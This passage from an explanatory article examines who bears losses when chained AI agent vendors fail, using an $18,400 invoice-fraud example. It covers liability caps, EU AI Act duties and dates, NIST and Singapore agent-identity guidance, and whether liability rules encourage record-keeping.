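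Contracts can lead to nearly the opposite result. Suppose nobody can recover the $18,400 from the fraudster. Vendor A's contract with the company limits its liability to $3,000, and vendor B's contract with vendor A limits vendor B's to $500. The company has no contract with vendor B. If both vendors pay up to their limits, the loss falls as follows:

| Party | Share of the loss | Could it have caught the wrong account number? |
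|---|---|---|
| Manager's company | $15,400 | Only by repeating the check it had delegated |
| Vendor A | $2,500 | Only by repeating vendor B's check |
| Vendor B | $500 | Yes |

The company could try to sue vendor B directly, but courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. If vendor B counted as a subagent, it would owe the company duties even without a contract. But the company would have to show that vendor B had agreed to act on its behalf, and vendor B may not have known the company existed.

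Liability caps still have a purpose, because a vendor that charges $20 to check 40 invoices can't afford to guarantee every payment. The vendor could offer a higher cap for a higher fee, but the assistant would need authority to buy that protection, and someone would have to decide how much the company needs.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on companies regardless of what their contracts say. Those most important for chains cover "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

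| Rules | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices and duties of general-purpose model providers | Already apply |
| Transparency duties | Have generally applied since August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images without consent | Have applied since December 2, 2026 |
| Value-chain, logging and deployer duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
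| The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Apply from 2028 |

The first two rows come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and the other dates from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Paying suppliers' invoices probably falls outside it, so these duties would not cover the 40 payments even in 2027. They would more likely cover a chain that helps decide who receives public benefits, like the one in Patil's example, if it operated in the EU.

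For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will give. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains that this suits agents badly because a system may connect to an outside service only while it is running, when a written agreement is hard to get. The service's operator may also not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, except general-purpose models, but a web service that costs nothing to use is usually not open source. Schnurr regards it as an open question whether such services may be exempt.

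An agent that the assistant finds through an Agent Card is in a similar position. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, and vendors could publish such terms for callers to accept before sending work. This would help only if the caller's agent had authority to accept the terms and they covered any agents further down the chain.

A company can also take on a provider's duties without building a model. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 25*, this happens when a company changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A firm that used a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider would have to cooperate with the firm.

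The Act's logging rules also don't cover a full chain. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems, called deployers, to keep only the logs under their control, for at least six months. A deployer could therefore comply and still have no record of what another vendor's agent did. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, but those people can't inspect an agent that another company keeps hidden.

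### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside organizations. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose demonstrating how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents. They ask how to handle delegated authority and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny them. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see data that an agent has combined, which is the problem in Tallam's business deal.

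The first project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the manager's company control its own assistant more than it would help the bank assess an unfamiliar vendor. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. As of mid-November 2026, the NIST center in charge had published a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows.

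NIST's *Back to the Future* draws on those comments to warn against two common habits. When people lend agents their passwords, it becomes unclear who acted. When agents ask for approval too often, people start clicking "allow" without thinking, so their approval is poor evidence of what they wanted. In a dispute, vendor B might produce a record of the manager's click, and the manager might truthfully say it was one of 60 that morning.

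Singapore's guidance deals more directly with outside vendors. Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, organizations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework itself is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA advises deployers to:

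- settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts
- ask vendors how their agents handle data, and whether they log tool calls and give each agent its own identity
- restrict the agent's access to sensitive data, or choose another product, if the vendor lacks these controls

It also recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, person or department, and making the agent's authority non-transferable by default. Vendor A's assistant then couldn't pass its permission to vendor B, which would need its own. That would make responsibility clearer, but someone would have to approve each new vendor. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't easily handle agents that create further agents. Its advice on contracts works best for vendors that a company chooses in advance.

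### Whether liability leads to better records

According to Flanagan, settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The threat of a lawsuit gives a careful vendor a reason to keep good records, which can show that it did its job. But a careless vendor may be better off without them, because the company that suffered the loss usually has to prove who was at fault.

A simple calculation shows how much the rules matter. Suppose vendor B is involved in ten disputed losses a year, each of $18,400, and is at fault in one. If it keeps no records, its customers have a 50 percent chance of proving that fault. If it keeps full records, they always can. Its expected yearly liability would be:

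| Rule | No records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| The customer must prove fault, no cap | $9,200 | $18,400 |
| The customer must prove fault, $500 cap per loss | $250 | $500 |
| Missing records count as fault, no cap | $184,000 | $18,400 |
| Missing records count as fault, $500 cap per loss | $5,000 | $500 |

Under the first two rules, keeping records doubles what vendor B pays. Under the last two, records save it money by clearing it of the nine losses it did not cause, although the cap reduces the saving from $165,600 to $4,500. The calculation leaves out other reasons to keep records, such as finding errors early and attracting cautious customers. But it suggests that liability alone is a weak incentive to keep records unless missing records count against the vendor.

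EU product liability law is about to include a rule of this kind. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised directive that covers software. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. However, the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help a company that lost money on an invoice. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

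Businesses would therefore have to put the rule in their contracts. The manager's company could require vendor A to keep specified records, accept that a missing record counts against it, and impose the same terms on every vendor its assistant calls. A bank or a large customer might get such terms, but a small company that accepts a vendor's standard contract probably would not.

Uncertainty about who is responsible can also lead companies to avoid chains. In a case study that IMDA includes, the drug company MSD confines the agents in its vendors' products to those vendors' own systems by default, because the agents may not have been thoroughly tested across platforms. This reduces the risk and leaves fewer handoffs to trace, but rules out jobs like the invoice check unless MSD makes an exception.
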